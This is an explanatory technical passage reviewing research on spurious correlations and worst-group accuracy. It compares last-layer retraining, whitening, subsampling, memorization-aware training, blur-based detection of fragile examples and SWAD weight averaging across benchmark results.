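LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out groups are as unequal as the training groups. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* did not find features converging on their class averages in ordinary training, so such convergence cannot explain the benefit. The paper also tested whether retraining finds a fairer max-margin classifier, but the new layer was still far from the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

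The researchers then varied the size of the minority relative to the majority from 5% to 100%, separately in the training and held-out data, while keeping the total amount of data in each stage constant. Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out groups were more equal than the training groups, and it did harm when they were less equal. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the worst-group accuracy of retraining correlated above 0.9 with that of ERM networks trained at the same group ratio. MultiNLI was an exception because accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

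The 2023 gains had two other sources. On CelebA and CivilComments, retraining started from networks that upsampling had already damaged. On Waterbirds, retraining used validation data in which the groups were closer in size than in the training set.

A simple memorization account does not easily explain this. The network has not memorized the held-out examples, so training on them should lead the new layer to use the core feature, even in the original proportions. They did not help in those proportions, although the new layer may have memorized the held-out minority examples too.

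### The scale of the features

A last layer might also prefer a spurious feature simply because it varies more than the core feature. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrite the quantity that a max-margin classifier minimizes as

$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Here λ<sub>k</sub> is the variance of the data along direction *k*, and *v<sub>k</sub>* is the weight on that direction after rescaling it to a variance of 1. If the spurious direction has a variance of 25 and the core direction a variance of 1, a weight of 1 adds 0.04 to the sum on the spurious direction and 1 on the core direction. Whitening removes correlations between features and rescales them so that every direction has a variance of 1, and it requires no group labels.

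In a simulation with 1,000 examples, 90% of them from the majority, the spurious feature was five times as large as the core feature. ERM did badly on the minority once there were enough noise features for the model to memorize the minority examples. Whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples, and still did far better than ERM when there were more.

Holstege and colleagues also derive the limiting weights when there are more noise features than examples. With the simulation's settings, the core feature contributes 0.97 to the margin and the spurious feature 0.02. The groups are still unequal and the classifier can still memorize, so those two conditions are not enough to produce the failure. But the core feature in this simulation has almost no noise. If the noise in both features were as large as the signal, the contributions would be 0.40 and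 0.24, and whitening would protect the minority much less.

### Discarding most of the data

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues based a remedy on their theory that a large network should use the core feature if doing so requires little memorization. They randomly discarded training examples until every group was the same size as the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set and 4.6% of Waterbirds.

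On CelebA, a large network trained on subsampled data had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best small network, trained on all the data with upweighted groups, had errors of 11.3% and 25.6%. With subsampling, larger networks did better on average and on the worst group, the reverse of the pattern under upweighting.

The earlier worked example, with 95 majority and 5 minority examples, shows how this can happen. Discarding 90 majority examples makes the groups symmetric, so the best classifier puts no weight on the spurious feature. The classifier still memorizes all ten remaining examples, with the private features supplying 0.86 of the margin on each. But it also classifies new examples from either group correctly, with a margin of 0.14, so in this case memorization is harmless when the groups are balanced.

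Idrissi and colleagues compared simple balancing with more elaborate methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, averaged over the four datasets. It also shows the change in percentage points when they allowed only weak regularization (no early stopping and a small weight decay).

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Change with weak regularization |
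|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | −9.4 |
| Drawing from each group equally often | 78.4 | −12.0 |
| Subsampling the larger groups | 78.8 | −1.5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | −10.3 |

Only subsampling worked about as well without strong regularization, as the theory of linear classifiers predicts.

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, where it reached 78.0% and subsampling reached 68.9%. Averaged over the other three datasets, subsampling was about a point better. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words help with only a small part of MultiNLI, so removing the correlation raises accuracy little, while discarding data lowers it a lot. Subsampling MultiNLI to equal group sizes would keep only about 4% of its sentence pairs.

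Subsampling can also work for a reason unrelated to memorization. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing group sizes can lower the worst-group error of a max-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. The examples nearest the boundary determine where it lies. A large group tends to contain more extreme examples than a small one, and these can push the boundary toward the small group. Groups of equal size have similar extremes, which keeps the boundary from shifting toward one of them.

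### Training against memorization

Bayat and colleagues designed memorization-aware training to remove the advantage of combining a spurious feature with memorized exceptions. They first train two networks, each on a random half of the data, in a way that encourages reliance on spurious features. Each network then predicts the labels of the half it has not seen. Its predictions on its own training examples would be useless because it would label the exceptions it had memorized correctly.

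A calibration step adjusts these predictions to match how often they are right. The final network then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x_i) + \log \bar p^{\,\mathrm{ho}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\big),\, y_i\Big)$$

where *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) contains the network's logits, its raw scores for each class, and p̄<sup>ho</sup> contains the calibrated held-out probabilities. A correct held-out prediction lowers an example's loss, and a wrong one raises it.

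Suppose the held-out predictions follow the background, which matches the label in 95 of 100 examples. After calibration, they give the correct label a probability of 0.95 for majority examples and 0.05 for minority examples. If the final network starts with equal scores for both classes, each majority example pushes on it with a strength of 0.05 and each minority example with a strength of 0.95. The group totals are 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 and 5 × 0.95 = 4.75. These totals cancel on the spurious feature and add up on the core feature. Under ERM, every example would push with a strength of 0.5, leaving a net push of 45 toward the spurious feature.

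The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. In every case the training data had no group labels.

| Dataset | ERM, group labels in validation | Memorization-aware, group labels in validation | ERM, no group labels | Memorization-aware, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 88.1 | 66.4 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 90.5 | 54.3 | 89.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 74.6 | 67.9 | 73.0 |
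| CivilComments | 69.5 | 74.0 | 67.2 | 68.1 |

The gain on CelebA would fall from 43 points to about 11 against the carefully tuned ERM baseline of Idrissi and colleagues, which reached 79.7%. The method also uses early stopping, so these results do not show whether the gain would last through long training.

Bayat and colleagues checked that memorization had decreased by estimating self-influence, which is how much the predicted probability of an example's correct label drops if that example is left out of training. In the ERM network, minority examples had higher self-influence than majority examples. Memorization-aware training lowered self-influence overall and made it similar across the groups.

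Less memorization might be a result of the improvement rather than its cause. A network that classifies by the bird does not have to memorize waterbirds on land, whatever led it to use the bird. In the numerical example, the shift balances the two groups' gradients, and nothing in the loss directly prevents memorization. A rival method in the same comparison infers groups from the same kind of held-out mistakes and then applies group DRO. Without group labels, it reached 88.1%, 89.1%, 72.1% and 72.2% on the four datasets, about equal on the first three and 4 points better on CivilComments. Most of the benefit may therefore come from finding the minority examples.

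Bayat and colleagues also show that memorization can be harmless. In a regression task with noisy targets, a model used example-specific features to fit the noise and still learned the underlying function. When those features were ten times larger, the model relied on them and only partly learned the function.

### Fragile examples

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* looks for memorized examples after training, when the loss is close to zero on every group. It blurs each training image and flags the image if the predicted class changes. The idea is that a small change to an image should alter a prediction based on that image's details, but not one based on a shared rule.

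On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% and 3.5% of the two majority groups. The procedure flagged 462 images, 169 of them from minority groups. Retraining the network while sampling flagged and unflagged images of each class equally often raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using the true groups instead raised it to 85.8%. These results come from one dataset and a single run.

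The difference between the groups fits the memorization account, but blurring also destroys fine detail, such as the shape of a bill, while leaving the colour of the water or forest. A network that had learned to recognize birds might also rely on the background when the bird becomes unclear, which would change its predictions mainly for minority images. Blurring new minority images that the network classifies correctly would help separate the two explanations. If its predictions for them changed just as often, the fragility could not come from memorizing those images.

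### Averaging weights for unseen domains

The remedies so far need at least a few minority examples. SWAD, the method of Cha and colleagues, addresses domains with no training examples at all. It averages the network's parameters over every step between *t<sub>s</sub>* and *t<sub>e</sub>*:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{t_e - t_s + 1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t$$

Parameter averaging starts when the validation loss on the training domains first stops improving, and ends when that loss has stayed 20% or 30% above its level when averaging began for several checks. Cha and colleagues think that parameters from later in training are overfitted to the training domains.

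They explain the benefit of averaging through flat minima, regions where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. A new domain changes the loss surface, so a solution in the middle of a flat region should suffer less than one at its edge. Their theorem bounds the error in a new domain, with high probability:

$$E_{\mathrm{new}}(\theta) < \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\hat E_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta+\Delta) + D + C$$

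The first term in the bound is the highest training error within a distance γ of the parameters, *D* measures how much the domains differ, and *C* depends on sample size. Flatness lowers only the first term, and *C* grows without limit as γ approaches zero, so the bound is more a reason to try the method than a prediction of its effect.

SWAD averaged 66.9% accuracy on five DomainBed datasets, 1.6 points above the best earlier result on each dataset and 3.6 above the published ERM figure. Part of the 3.6-point gain came from longer training. Cha and colleagues tripled the number of steps on DomainNet, which alone raised ERM's accuracy on unseen domains there from 40.9% to 44.0%. SWAD's average gain over their own ERM runs was 2.7 points.

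Their tests of the averaging window show how much of the benefit comes from avoiding late parameters. The table gives OOD accuracy in percent.

| Steps averaged | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|
| Last 1,000 of 5,000 | 86.6 | 76.9 |
| Chosen start to the end of training | 87.1 | 77.6 |
| Chosen start to chosen end | 87.1 | 78.9 |

Leaving out the late steps made no difference on PACS and added 1.3 points on VLCS. Teterwak and colleagues got better results without choosing the window this way. SWAD also raised in-distribution accuracy on PACS from 96.6% to 97.7%, so it may work partly by reducing overfitting in the classical sense.

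The evidence for flatness is also mixed. Another method for finding flat minima raised in-distribution accuracy on PACS by 0.8 points but out-of-distribution accuracy by an insignificant 0.2.

The failure of CutMix gives clearer evidence of overfitting to training domains. CutMix pastes part of one training image onto another. On PACS, it raised ID accuracy by 1.0 point but lowered OOD accuracy by 1.5 points. These results compare finished networks, so they do not show whether OOD accuracy fell during training.

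### Dependence on group labels

Most remedies for rare groups use group labels, if only to choose the hyperparameters and the checkpoint. Every method that Idrissi and colleagues tested did noticeably worse without group labels at that stage. For memorization-aware training, removing them hardly mattered on CelebA, but on CivilComments it reduced the gain over ERM from 4.5 points to 0.9. A method's measured success can therefore depend as much on how researchers selected the model as on the mechanism they meant to test.

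Most benchmarks also have more minority examples for validation than a real application would. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared last-layer retraining, group DRO and three methods that use explanations of the model's predictions. It used small image datasets in which the spurious correlation was extremely strong in both the training and validation data. This left so few minority examples for validation that the choice of settings became unreliable.

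An engineer who chooses settings by their accuracy on a few minority images can greatly overestimate how well the model will do on that group. Suppose the validation set has 10 minority images, and 20 combinations of settings all have a true minority accuracy of 70%. If their errors are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one combination gets 9 or 10 images right. The engineer would pick that combination and expect a minority accuracy of at least 90% instead of 70%.

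The study also tested whether Spectral Relevance Analysis could supply the missing group labels. The method produces a heatmap of the pixels that influenced each prediction and clusters similar heatmaps, so that images the network classified by a watermark, for example, fall into one cluster. It had trouble with complex features and very small minority groups.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which needs no group labels, was the most consistent remedy in the comparison. It adds copies of training images, changed just enough to reverse the model's prediction. If the change affects only a spurious feature, the copy keeps its original label and becomes an exception to the correlation between that feature and the label. Such copies make the feature less predictive and also give the network more exceptions to memorize, so the method's success fits several possible causes.

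### Why a working remedy does not prove its cause

A remedy can work for a different reason from the one that motivated it. Engineers use weight decay to limit overfitting, and on CelebA Izmailov and colleagues found that leaving it out lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy by about 5 points. But the network trained without weight decay had the highest worst-group accuracy of all after they retrained its last layer, so weight decay had improved the weighting of the features rather than the features themselves. Similarly, when reinforcement learning restores accuracy lost in supervised fine-tuning, the recovery shows that the model could regain the ability, but not why the ability declined.

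Group balance is the hardest influence to rule out. Subsampling, retraining on balanced data and rebalancing on fragile examples all change it directly, and memorization-aware training changes it through the loss. The success of these methods is strong evidence that group imbalance contributes to the problem, but weaker evidence about memorization, because balancing the groups makes a network less likely to rely on the spurious feature whether or not it can memorize.

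An experiment could vary memorization and group proportions separately. Waterbirds images are composites, so researchers could generate new ones throughout training from a large stock of birds and backgrounds. They could compare this with repeated passes through a fixed set, running each version once with 5% minority examples and once with equal groups. If memorization is the main cause, fresh images should raise worst-group accuracy substantially even at 5%. If the proportions matter by themselves, most of the accuracy gap between groups should remain until the groups are equal.
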